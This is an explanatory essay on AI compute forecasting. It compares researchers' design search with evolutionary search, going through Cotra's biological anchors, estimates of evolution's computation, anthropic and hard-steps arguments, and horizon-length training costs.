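# Can human research effort replace evolutionary search in AI compute forecasts?

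## What does it mean to compare AI researchers with evolution?

Forecasters of advanced AI often start by estimating how much computation it would take to create such a system and when a developer will be able to afford it. Nobody can measure the computation needed for a system that does not yet exist, so some forecasters base their estimate on biology. Evolution produced human intelligence, and one can estimate very roughly how much computation animal nervous systems performed while that happened.

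A forecaster who starts from the computation evolution used must decide how much of evolution's search AI developers have to repeat. Natural selection relies on random variation and has no foresight. Researchers read, reason and learn from failed experiments, so they may need far fewer attempts to find a good design. Different assumptions about how many fewer can shift a forecast by decades.

### Two loops: learning, and the search for a learner

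AI compute forecasts measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. The totals are so large that writers give them as powers of ten and compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A training process that takes 10^24 FLOP uses three orders of magnitude more computation than one that takes 10^21.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The architecture is the set of units in the network and how they connect. The learning algorithm is the rule for changing the parameters in response to data. Nearly all large systems use some form of gradient descent, in which the computer works out, for every parameter at once, which small change would reduce the error on a batch of examples, makes those changes, and repeats this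 many thousands of times. Hyperparameters are settings researchers choose beforehand, such as the size of each step or the number of layers. A training run is the whole process, from arbitrary starting parameters to a finished model.

Natural selection fits a similar description. A genome carries instructions for growing a brain that learns, not a list of what the adult animal knows. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, emphasised this difference in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), where TAI stands for transformative AI. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, while the brain it builds has some 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Evolution therefore searched among compact recipes for brains, a far smaller space than all possible large brains. Mutation and sexual reproduction produced new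 recipes, and animals whose recipes served them better left more offspring.

The comparison involves two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a single design learns, as an animal does over its lifetime or, on the usual reading, a network does over one training run (some critics match the loops up differently). The outer loop is the search over designs, which natural selection carries out in biology and researchers carry out in AI by choosing architectures, learning algorithms and hyperparameters, sometimes with the help of automated search.

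### Counting what a search costs

The cost of finding a good learner then has a simple form:

**total computation = (number of designs tried × computation per trial) + cost of judging the trials**

The last term is easy to overlook. An evolutionary algorithm varies candidates, keeps the better ones and repeats, so it needs a way to score each candidate. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that this scoring typically takes the most computing power. To compare two designs for a mind, a program may have to simulate their development, learning and behaviour. In the formula above, the learner's own computing belongs to the trial, while the simulated surroundings and the scoring belong to the judging. Natural selection took place in the physical world, but an engineer who evolves minds on a computer needs computing power to provide a substitute. Cotra's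 model has no separate term for running the environment. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions this choice.

To see how the terms interact, suppose each trial takes 10^20 FLOP of learning and another 10^18 FLOP to judge. Suppose also that a researcher finds a good design after 50 trials, while a blind search needs a million.

| | Researcher | Blind search |
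|---|---|---|
| Designs tried | 50 | 1,000,000 |
| Learning | 5 × 10^21 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Judging | 5 × 10^19 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Total | 5.05 × 10^21 FLOP | 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP |

The researcher's search efficiency gain, the factor by which the required computation falls, is 20,000, or a little over four orders of magnitude. All of it comes from trying fewer designs. The researcher could also use less computation on most trials, for example by testing the first 49 designs on networks that need only a hundredth as much and training only the last at full size. If judging the designs takes the same computation as before, the total drops to about 2 × 10^20 FLOP and the gain rises to roughly 500,000. This works only if small trials predict the results of large ones.

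If each trial took 10^22 FLOP to judge, because the design had to be tested on a long task, the researcher would still gain a factor of 20,000 from trying fewer designs, but the total compute for the researcher's search would rise about a hundredfold. A search can therefore use far less compute than evolution and still need more than is available.

With full-size trials, the gain in this example cannot exceed a million, because even a researcher who guesses right the first time must run and judge one full trial. The FLOP count in the table also leaves out the hours of thought and earlier experiments. The researcher may have needed only 50 trials because colleagues had already run thousands.

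### Why a forecast needs a view on the outer loop

Cotra's report estimated when a developer might be able to afford the computation to train a transformative model, meaning a single trained model whose wide use would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra's benchmark for that change was a tenfold speed-up in economic growth, with the world economy doubling about every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Cotra first estimated how many FLOP it would take to train such a model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020, then projected when that much computation would become affordable as hardware got cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew. The median estimate was about 2050, according to a 2022 summary by the research group Epoch AI.

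Earlier forecasters mostly left out the outer loop. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra described a tradition associated with Ray Kurzweil and others, who estimated the brain's computing power and then predicted when a machine that powerful would be cheap. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned this way and expected such hardware in inexpensive machines in the 2020s. But a computer that could run a brain-like program is of little use without the program, and Cotra thought the older forecasts gave dates that were too early because they left out the search for that program.

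The compute needed for the search depends on how much of it remains to be done, and the report's six hypotheses, or anchors, differ on this. The lifetime anchor, about 10^24 FLOP before adjustment, is the computation one human brain does while growing up. It assumes that researchers can write down a learning algorithm as good as an infant's without a compute-intensive search. The evolution anchor, about 10^41 FLOP, assumes that they have to redo the search that produced that algorithm, about as efficiently as natural selection did. The genome anchor lies in between and assumes a search over something as compact as a genome, but with the efficiency of ordinary machine learning. The other three anchors scale up the neural networks of 2020 to roughly the size of a brain, which assumes that existing architectures and gradient descent are good enough to build on.

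Evolution's contribution mattered to Cotra because people learn so much faster than machines. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Cotra equated with some 3,000 years of reading at human speed. Cotra doubted that researchers could design by hand an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person, and thought a more likely route was meta-learning, which uses gradient descent to find a model that has its own, better way of learning. In that case, a training run performs part of the outer loop's search, and the compute it needs depends on how hard efficient learning is to find.

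### The argument before it had numbers

The idea that evolution's success should encourage engineers is much older than these estimates. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), by Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, argued that if nature has evolved something, designing an equally good version cannot be impossibly hard. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and intelligence had arisen several times, in octopuses and crows as well as in mammals.

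Moravec also argued that engineers should be quicker than evolution. In his view, culture and technology run essentially the same process as evolution, trying many possibilities, selecting the best and combining successes from separate lines of work. They also use methods that biology lacked, such as exchanging ideas and predicting how simple situations will turn out. Moravec recognized that working in stages does not by itself put engineers ahead, since evolution did so too, from proteins to cells to organs. Any designer does better by perfecting small units before joining them, because the number of possible assemblies grows exponentially with the number of parts. With ten options for each of twenty parts there are 10^20 combinations, while five separate stages of four parts each require only 50,000 checks, plus some planning.

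In 1976, Moravec thought a lack of raw computing power was holding AI back, with machines a hundred thousand to a million times too slow. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note filed under the initials JMC, responds to a companion essay and doubts that the AI ideas of the time would reach human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. In the terms used here, faster hardware allows more inner-loop computation, but the missing piece might be in the outer loop.

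The flight analogy has the same gap. Birds proved that flight was possible, but they did not show how much searching it would take to find a working aircraft. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* includes the objection that engineers might have had to do as evolution did, building successive generations of flying machines and adjusting the blueprints after each round of crashes. They did not have to, but that is one favourable case, and it does not settle how hard the search for minds will be.

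In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec wrote that engineers seemed to be retracing evolution's path ten million times faster. Large computers had gained about as much capacity in each decade since the Second World War as the largest nervous systems had gained in every hundred million years. But this figure compares bits of memory with numbers of neurons, so it measures how quickly the hardware grew, not how many designs either process had to try.

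The philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument in its simplest form in *The Singularity* (2010): evolution produced human-level intelligence; if evolution could do that, then we can produce AI before long; so, barring catastrophe or a decision not to, there will be AI before long. The reasoning behind the second step is that evolution produced intelligence without having any intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should in principle be able to produce it much faster. Chalmers acknowledged that one could object that evolution needed an enormously complex history or an enormous amount of luck.

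"Before long" meant within centuries, which makes the second premise much easier to accept than it would be in a forecast where the difference between 2040 and 2080 matters. Even so, Chalmers later wrote in a reply to commentators that the argument should be secondary to the case for copying the brain directly in software.

### Two arguments with one missing premise

Shulman and Bostrom noticed that neither Moravec nor Chalmers had said whether engineers would copy evolution's method or only take its success as evidence that they could succeed too. These are different arguments that need different support.

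The first is the *argument from problem difficulty*:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it was non-hard for them, then human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably manage it before too long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

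The second, the *argument from evolutionary algorithms*, keeps the first two premises and replaces the rest:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence was non-hard for evolutionary processes.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to run evolutionary algorithms that apply, within a human timescale, as much selection as our ancestors underwent.
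4. So before long we will be able to evolve systems with human-level intelligence on computers.

"Non-hard" means roughly that a path of small improvements leads from primitive nervous systems to human brains, so evolution would often find it. The second premise does not follow from the first, because any species able to ask the question will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, however unlikely that was. This problem affects both arguments equally.

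The two arguments differ in their third premise. In the argument from problem difficulty, this premise is the step from what natural selection can do to what engineers can do. Shulman and Bostrom grant that someone might believe it out of confidence in human ingenuity or in AI researchers' ability to find new tricks, but they insist that evidence for such confidence has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. The history of life shows how evolutionary search fared and contains no information about search by human researchers.

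The argument from evolution is useful only to people who are moderately optimistic about AI researchers. They think engineers are roughly as capable as evolution, or moderately better, and want to know whether the problem is within that range. Someone with enough confidence in researchers' cleverness doesn't need the argument, because they would expect researchers to solve even problems that blind search could not.

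The argument from evolutionary algorithms looks safer because engineers would only have to rerun a process that has already worked. Shulman and Bostrom checked its third premise, a claim about computing power, and found that a straightforward rerun would stay out of reach even after another century of hardware progress at the historical pace. The argument works only if engineers can run the search with far less computation than evolution used, and Shulman and Bostrom could find no good basis for estimating how much less. This second argument therefore also depends on the search efficiency gain, which is implicit in the first argument's phrase "not extremely difficult" but must be given a number here.

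Comparing finished products offers outside evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Cotra told Filan that human artefacts tend to be worse than their natural counterparts, though they are improving. For example, a camera has lower resolution than an eye and costs more to make. But a small fraction of humanity had worked on cameras for about a century, while eyes evolved over a vastly longer run of trials. Humans could therefore be very efficient at searching for designs even though their cameras are still worse than eyes. Judging their efficiency would require knowing how many designs each side tried and the resources each trial required.

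## How much computation did evolution use, and was Earth lucky?

A forecaster can estimate how much computation evolution used by multiplying the number of animals alive at a typical moment, the computation each nervous system performed per second, and the number of seconds this went on. Published totals range from under 10^41 FLOP to about 10^60. They differ more in what they count than in their biological assumptions.

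### Counting worms

Cotra first estimated how long nervous systems have been evolving. Nearly all animals have neurons, so nervous systems probably appeared around the time animals split off from other organisms with complex cells, about 600 million years ago. That is roughly 2 × 10^16 seconds, which Cotra rounded to 10^16.

For the number of animals, Cotra used nematodes, a phylum of small worms. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at any moment, and Cotra took 10^21. The laboratory nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and Cotra assumed that each worm performs about 10,000 FLOP per second. So:

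**10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP**

Cotra uses a worm to stand in for the ancestors of humans because tiny animals are numerous enough to make up for their small brains. Today's nematodes together perform about 10^25 FLOP/s. Seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, perform slightly less, about 7 × 10^24. But for almost all of animal history there were few people or none, while the population of tiny animals has probably stayed much the same. The average animal in the count is therefore something like a worm.

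*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) cites an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At Cotra's rate, the worms perform that much computation in about two seconds.

Cotra called these numbers rough and gave two reasons they might be too low. The count leaves out whatever came before true neurons. And for early animals with very few neurons, simulating their DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems.

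### Counting insects

Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead of animals. They left out the 4–6 × 10^30 bacteria and other simple cells alive today because engineers with electric computers don't need to reinvent the chemistry of the cell. This choice is debatable, and they cite Eric Baum's view that the organisation of the genome, which is older than nervous systems, is part of what makes evolutionary search work.

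The estimate starts with 10^19 insects and gives each one the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly. This is generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. The result is 10^24 neurons, and multiplying by ten to include crustaceans, birds, mammals and all other animals brings the total to 10^25.

Next, they estimated the computation needed to simulate one neuron, which depends on how much of the cell's behaviour the simulation reproduces. Finally, they assumed that a computer must simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, and so run a billion times faster than nature. Their published estimate is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s.

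This is a speed, and Cotra's 10^41 is a total. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the printed range comes to between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The top of the range follows from the inputs, but the bottom does not, as the calculation for each kind of neuron model shows:

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats groups of neurons as units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 FLOP |
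| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^44 FLOP |
| Electrically realistic (Hodgkin–Huxley) | 1.2 million | 10^40 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^47 FLOP |
| Many compartments per neuron | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP |

The least compute-intensive model they describe gives 10^34 FLOP/s. Getting down to 10^31 would require each neuron to use only a thousandth of an operation per second.

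The difference affects Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that a century of hardware progress would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and computers were gaining an order of magnitude every 6.7 years, or about fifteen orders in a century. That would bring them to 10^31 FLOP/s, almost exactly the printed low end. By the corrected figure, they would still be a thousand times too slow, so it supports their conclusion better than the printed one does.

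With the corrected low end, the two estimates are also close. At one FLOP/s per neuron, 10^25 neurons perform 10^25 FLOP/s, the same as Cotra's worms. The remaining factor of three comes from using a billion years, or about 3 × 10^16 seconds, instead of 10^16 seconds. But the estimates match only at the lowest setting for compute per neuron. A more detailed neuron model can raise the total by ten orders of magnitude, and neuroscientists have not settled which level of detail matters for intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt note that estimates for the human brain alone range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

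### Adding a world for the animals to live in

Both counts cover only nervous systems and omit the simulated environment that a rerun of evolution would also need. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, compares this to training AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, which required a simulated board as well as a neural network. He thought simulating the environment might add many orders of magnitude but did not know how many.

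Jennifer Lin, whose review Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, added that a brain needs at least part of a body, with senses and limbs that connect it to its surroundings, or selection would have nothing to act on. Given the state of virtual reality, Lin did not expect the technology to be an obstacle. Simulating this might still take a significant fraction of the total computation, but Lin gave no figure.

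Ahuja and Schmidt estimate the compute for two of Sempere's examples. A computer that runs the video game Minecraft can do about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, or 5 × 10^27 FLOP over 10^16 seconds. A supercomputer that simulated the Earth's atmosphere could do 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or about 4 × 10^29 FLOP over the same period. The second total overestimates what that model requires, because the supercomputer took only about 25 minutes to simulate a day of weather. Both totals are negligible compared with 10^41 FLOP.

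These estimates cover only a single coarse world, though. If each of the 10^21 worms needed surroundings as detailed as one Minecraft player's, the environment would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, and the computation for the brains would be negligible by comparison. If the environment instead gets as much computation as the brains, 10^25 FLOP/s, each plot ten metres square on the Earth's surface gets about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is comparable to a consumer graphics card. Dividing the same total among the worms gives each only 10^4 FLOP/s. The size of the correction therefore depends largely on whether tiny animals need a detailed world, and nobody has shown that they do.

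### Atoms and sunlight

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blog post by meanderingmoose, rejects the focus on neurons in estimates of evolution's computation. It grants that neural computation is the right thing to count for a single lifetime, because each firing of a synapse helps the brain learn. But evolution changes DNA, and an animal's brain activity affects which DNA is passed on only through the animal's survival and reproduction. The same is true of its heart, its gut and the weather around it. On this view, a true upper bound has to include all of these processes, down to the molecules.

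The calculation allows 10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people, a factor of 10^6 for the rest of life and the environment, and one operation per atom per second. Over 10^16 seconds, these factors multiply to 10^60 FLOP. (The post prints 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt take to be a typing error.) One operation per atom per second is far too low for a real molecular simulation, since every atom's motion depends on its neighbours, and the factor of 10^6 has no stated basis. The author did not expect AI developers to need nearly this much computation and concluded only that forecasters should be less certain. The total may be too small to serve as a ceiling on the computation needed for a faithful copy of natural history, and it gives little indication of how much of natural history a copy would need to include.

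The researcher Ege Erdil set a limit from physics instead. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil started from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information. Ahuja and Schmidt lay out the steps. The Earth takes in and radiates about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-23 joules, so the planet could pay for about 10^47 erasures a year. Then come the deductions:

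- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which makes each erasure a hundred times more expensive.
- One FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures.
- Real physical systems work four to five orders of magnitude above the minimum energy.
- Evolution had the use of only a hundredth to a thousandth of the planet's energy.

Together these remove ten to thirteen orders of magnitude. Erdil chose 10^36 FLOP a year, towards the generous end, which gives 10^45 over a billion years. This method is attractive because scientists know the Earth's energy budget well, and that budget caps the answer whatever one assumes about worms or insects. However, the cap applies only to the computation that nature performed. A digital copy of a natural process can use far more energy than the process did, as Ahuja and Schmidt point out, so the environment problem remains.

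Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten the limit by assuming that the Earth as a whole turns energy into computation no more efficiently than a human does. The spreadsheet behind their work, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the energy available by the energy a person uses per FLOP. This gives an upper limit of about 2 × 10^40 FLOP if the energy per FLOP covers the whole body, or about 6 × 10^40 if it covers only the brain. Both limits are slightly below Cotra's 10^41, and Ahuja and Schmidt suggested that readers who accept the method lower the anchor accordingly.

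These limits are probably much too low. The same table gives 6.19 × 10^46 as the upper limit under Landauer's principle, which is close to the number of bit erasures Earth's energy supply allows in one year. The calculation seems to have left out the multiplication by a billion years. A rough check supports this. A brain that uses 20 watts and performs 10^15 FLOP/s performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, 4 × 10^24 joules a year for a billion years would allow 2 × 10^47 FLOP. If evolution had only a hundredth to a thousandth of that energy, the total would be between 2 × 10^44 and 2 × 10^45 FLOP, which is close to Erdil's estimate.

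| Estimate | What it counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Nervous systems, with a worm as the average animal | 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, recalculated | Nervous systems, from crude to detailed models | 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 |
| Sempere's examples added to Cotra | The same, plus one shared, coarse world | 10^41 |
| Erdil | Computation that the Earth's energy could support | 10^45 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, as printed | The same, at human efficiency, apparently for one year | 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 |
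| *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound* | Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10^60 |

### Could an artificial world be cheaper?

The natural environment may be a poor guide to what is needed to evolve intelligence on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom saw no reason why the best environment for this should be the one most like the ancestral Earth. An engineer who wants abstract reasoning can build an environment that rewards it, without using computation to select for quick reflexes or sharp eyesight. AI programs already developed in very abstract settings, such as symbolic mathematics or simple game tournaments. Shulman and Bostrom also thought a good test of an animal's abilities could take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a lifetime. A sceptic could still insist on a physically realistic world, and in the extreme case, where every particle matters, no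 computer would ever be big enough.

They also considered giving the evolving minds robot bodies instead of simulating a world. The environment would then need no computation, but the physical world can't be sped up, so repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

Cotra likewise expected the environment to need substantially less computation than the agent inside it. The clearest case is next-word prediction, where the environment is text and needs almost no computation.

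An environment that takes little compute to simulate also weakens the argument, because the search no longer repeats a process that has already worked. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours trying to work out the simplest world that could produce intelligence. They gave up, partly because they would have been guessing what a different process might do rather than measuring what evolution did. So far, nobody has been able to offer a low compute estimate for a process known to produce intelligence.

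### One planet is a biased sample

The estimates so far assume that one run of evolution is enough. Suppose instead that only one in a million planets with Earth's animals and history produces a species as intelligent as ours. A developer who reran Earth's history would then need a million attempts on average, which would raise 10^41 FLOP to 10^47. Our own existence doesn't rule this out, because anyone who asks whether Earth was lucky must live on a planet where such a species evolved (an observation selection effect).

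Shulman and Bostrom contrast two extremes. In one, intelligence develops on most planets that have life. In the other, it develops on one in 10^1000. What people should conclude from their own existence depends on which of two rules they follow:

- The *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA) tells observers to reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, meaning a group such as "humans" or "evolved intelligent beings".
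- The *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), which philosophers usually add to the first rule, tells them to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal.

A thought experiment shows how SSA and SIA differ. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake up and then learn that your room number is ten or lower. Under SSA, you start out thinking heads and tails are equally likely. A low number was certain if the coin landed heads and had a 1 per cent chance if it landed tails, so you now think heads is a hundred times as likely. Under SIA, you start out thinking tails is a hundred times as likely, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Learning that your number is low then makes heads and tails equally likely.

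If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, then under SSA the fact that humans evolved is not by itself evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence appeared, whether such planets are common or rare. Under SIA, the same fact strongly favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily. If the easy and hard hypotheses start out equally likely, SIA makes the easy one 10^1000 times as likely as the hard one, because it implies 10^1000 times as many observers like us. Even if scientific evidence favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, the easy hypothesis would remain far more likely.

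SIA favours an intermediate difficulty for the evolution of intelligence, rather than the easiest possible. If intelligence arose quickly wherever there was life, few civilisations would appear as late in their planet's history as ours did, or see no sign of others. Shulman and Bostrom think SIA is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

Many people are wary of SIA because it draws such a strong conclusion from so little observation. It also implies that anyone who gives any chance at all to there being infinitely many observers like us should be certain that they exist. People who accept these results can rely on the argument from evolution without further evidence. Everyone else has to look at the history of life for facts that would have been different if humans had been lucky.

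### What octopuses and crows add

Under SSA, traits outside the human line of descent are good evidence of how easily such traits evolve, because observers would exist without them. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation. If it occurs on either 1 per cent or 100 per cent of planets with observers, finding bats on Earth makes the second hypothesis a hundred times as likely.

The same reasoning applies to clever animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves and hide food from thieves. Elephants, whose line split off about 100 million years ago, show signs of number sense and empathy. Evolution seems to have produced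 complex learning from a primitive nervous system several times, so this was probably not a fluke.

This evidence has two gaps. First, all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so a lucky accident in the first nervous systems would have benefited them all. Similarly, eyes developed separately in many lineages, but all rely on light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. Second, no other species has reached human-level intelligence. This is weaker evidence of luck than it looks, because the first species to get there tends to occupy the niche and drive out its rivals, as humans did with their closest relatives.

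In slides for a talk on the subject, Shulman listed three possibilities that remain consistent with the evidence under SSA: human-level intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, the step from octopus or crow to human is hard, or the common ancestor had an unusually extensible kind of brain. An AI developer would like to rule out the last two, but comparisons between living animals cannot do so.

### Hard steps

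Timing is a separate clue. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in the 1980s that intelligence took about four billion years to appear on Earth, nearly as long as the planet can support life. Biologists have no direct way to estimate how long it typically takes. Humans would probably have arrived earlier if it usually took much less time. If it usually takes far longer, it appears on only a few planets, often late in the period when they can support life. Carter concluded that intelligence is probably rare.

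That favours the pessimists, but the same model limits how much luck was involved. A step is *hard* if it would take longer on average than the planet's habitable period. If *n* hard steps must happen in order, and each has a small, constant chance of happening each year, the probability of finishing them all by time *t* grows as *t^n*. The Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left out of about 5.5 billion, so humans arrived when about 80 per cent of the time was gone. Among planets that finish in time, the fraction that finish at least this early is therefore 0.8^*n*.

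The fraction is 80 per cent with one hard step, 21 per cent with seven and about 1 per cent with twenty. Shulman and Bostrom report the seven-step figure from the economist Robin Hanson. If evolution had needed hundreds of lucky accidents, it would almost always have finished closer to the deadline.

The model also predicts when the hard steps could have happened. Hanson compared evolution to someone who has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, and considered only the attempts that succeed. In those attempts, even a lock that normally takes a million years to open will have taken about a quarter of an hour, because taking much longer would have meant running out of time. Hard steps therefore look equally long, whatever their real difficulty, and about as long as the time left at the end.

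On Earth, each hard step would take hundreds of millions of years. The human line separated from the chimpanzees' only about six million years ago, so Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step fits into that time. Erdil goes further, arguing that if the change from ape to human were a typical hard step, there would have to be about a hundred hard steps in total. That number fits neither the Earth's remaining lifespan nor the long gaps between earlier events such as the arrival of multicellular life.

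The timing of evolution on Earth cannot reveal every kind of luck. Suppose nervous systems appear quickly on most planets, but only one kind in a million can evolve into a human-level brain, and whichever kind appears first prevents the others from evolving. Planets that produced human-level brains would then have been extremely lucky, even though their evolutionary timelines looked ordinary. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge this case, which should worry AI developers most because the luck is in the design of the brain.

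Other scientists doubt that there were hard steps at all. In *We Might Not Be So Strange*, Ball (2025) reports research suggesting that the steps may be less improbable than Carter thought and that environmental conditions matter more. For instance, if complex animals had to wait for oxygen to build up in the atmosphere, their late arrival is little evidence of how difficult they were to evolve.

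### Turning luck into FLOP

The simplest correction multiplies the estimate by the number of planets needed for one success. Erdil used Hanson's model of expanding alien civilisations, which implies about one such civilisation per 10^20 planets. Multiplying by 10^20 would make the evolution anchor useless as a limit.

A commenter on the post objected that many short searches are worth much less than one long one. In the hard-steps model it is possible to work out how much less. The chance of success grows as *t^n*, so ten times as much time on a single planet raises it by a factor of 10^*n*. To turn a chance of one in 10^20 into a likely success, the search has to run 10^(20/*n*) times as long:

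- With one hard step, this adds twenty orders of magnitude.
- With two, it adds ten.
- With ten, which Erdil took as Hanson's estimate, it adds only two.

Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil concluded the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude. That would put Cotra's figure between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP. Erdil's limit depends heavily on Hanson's model, which Ahuja and Schmidt themselves read as implying about six steps, with a plausible range of three to twelve. Erdil remained unsure about the whole approach.

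The correction could also be zero. If the abilities that matter for AI all developed within the past ten million years, as Erdil thought possible, they came too quickly to include a hard step. The origin of life may have been wildly improbable, but that luck doesn't count because AI developers start with working computers and don't have to repeat it. That leaves the period between the first neurons and the apes, and a fluke is unlikely for much of it because octopuses and crows evolved intelligence separately. The case for adding the full six orders of magnitude therefore depends mostly on the first nervous systems, since every clever animal on Earth descends from the same ancestor at that stage and there is no independent case to compare.

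## How large a saving do the forecasts assume?

Cotra's report gives each of its six hypotheses its own median and probability. The gap between a hypothesis's median and the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP implies a saving, but the calculation includes no estimate of how much better researchers are at searching than evolution. Reading the gap as the researchers' saving is therefore an inference, and other assumptions also contribute to it.

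### Six medians

| Hypothesis | Median FLOP | Probability | Orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 10^28 (10^27 before an adjustment) | 5% | 13 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 10 |
| Genome anchor | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 7.5 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 6.5 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 3 |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 10% | 0 |
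| More than any of these | none given | 10% | negative |

(The summary by Epoch AI has slightly different medians and weights for the short and long horizons.)

The probabilities are Cotra's personal judgements, and Cotra expected other people's to differ. Cotra gave an 80 per cent chance that the long-horizon hypothesis or one requiring less compute would work, and the long-horizon median is a thousandth of the evolution anchor. Cotra thought someone else might reasonably put that chance at a third, but not much lower. Averaging the six gaps with Cotra's weights gives a saving of a little over six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a few million.

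The last row covers the possibility that even evolution's computation would not be enough. Cotra could imagine someone defending a probability of 25 per cent here, but not 50. One reason was that training AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP, which is less than the world's animals perform in a second. If researchers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons.

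Cotra adjusted the lifetime anchor because companies had not yet built a transformative model, a reason unrelated to search. AlphaStar cost around a million dollars to train, and many companies could have paid for a much larger run. If such a run were enough for a transformative model, Cotra reasoned, somebody would probably have trained one already. Cotra therefore ruled out values below 10^23 FLOP and discounted those up to 10^27, which removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime distribution and raised its median tenfold. This reduced the implied saving from fourteen orders of magnitude to thirteen.

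### What a horizon is

The three neural network hypotheses differ only in their horizon length, which Epoch AI defines as roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to a model has made it better or worse. The unit is the subjective second, the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that amount of data is three or four words. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one that learns to run a company might need years of experience before anyone could tell whether a change had helped.

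Cotra's formula multiplies three quantities:

**training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of episodes**

Each episode lasts one horizon. Larger models need more episodes, roughly 1,700 × *P*^0.8 for a model with *P* parameters.

For example, Cotra estimated the cost of training a model to pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. The model has 3 × 10^9 parameters and performs 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, which puts it between a bee and a mouse. A person needs hours to learn a new game well, so Cotra set the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. The formula gives about 6.5 × 10^10 episodes and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. With a horizon of one second, training the same model would have cost about $65,000.

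For a transformative model, Cotra assumed 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times the estimate for a human brain, and about 3 × 10^14 parameters. The horizons are:

- **Short:** one second to 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds.
- **Medium:** 17 minutes to 12 days, with a median of about nine hours.
- **Long:** 12 days to 32 years, with a median of about a year.

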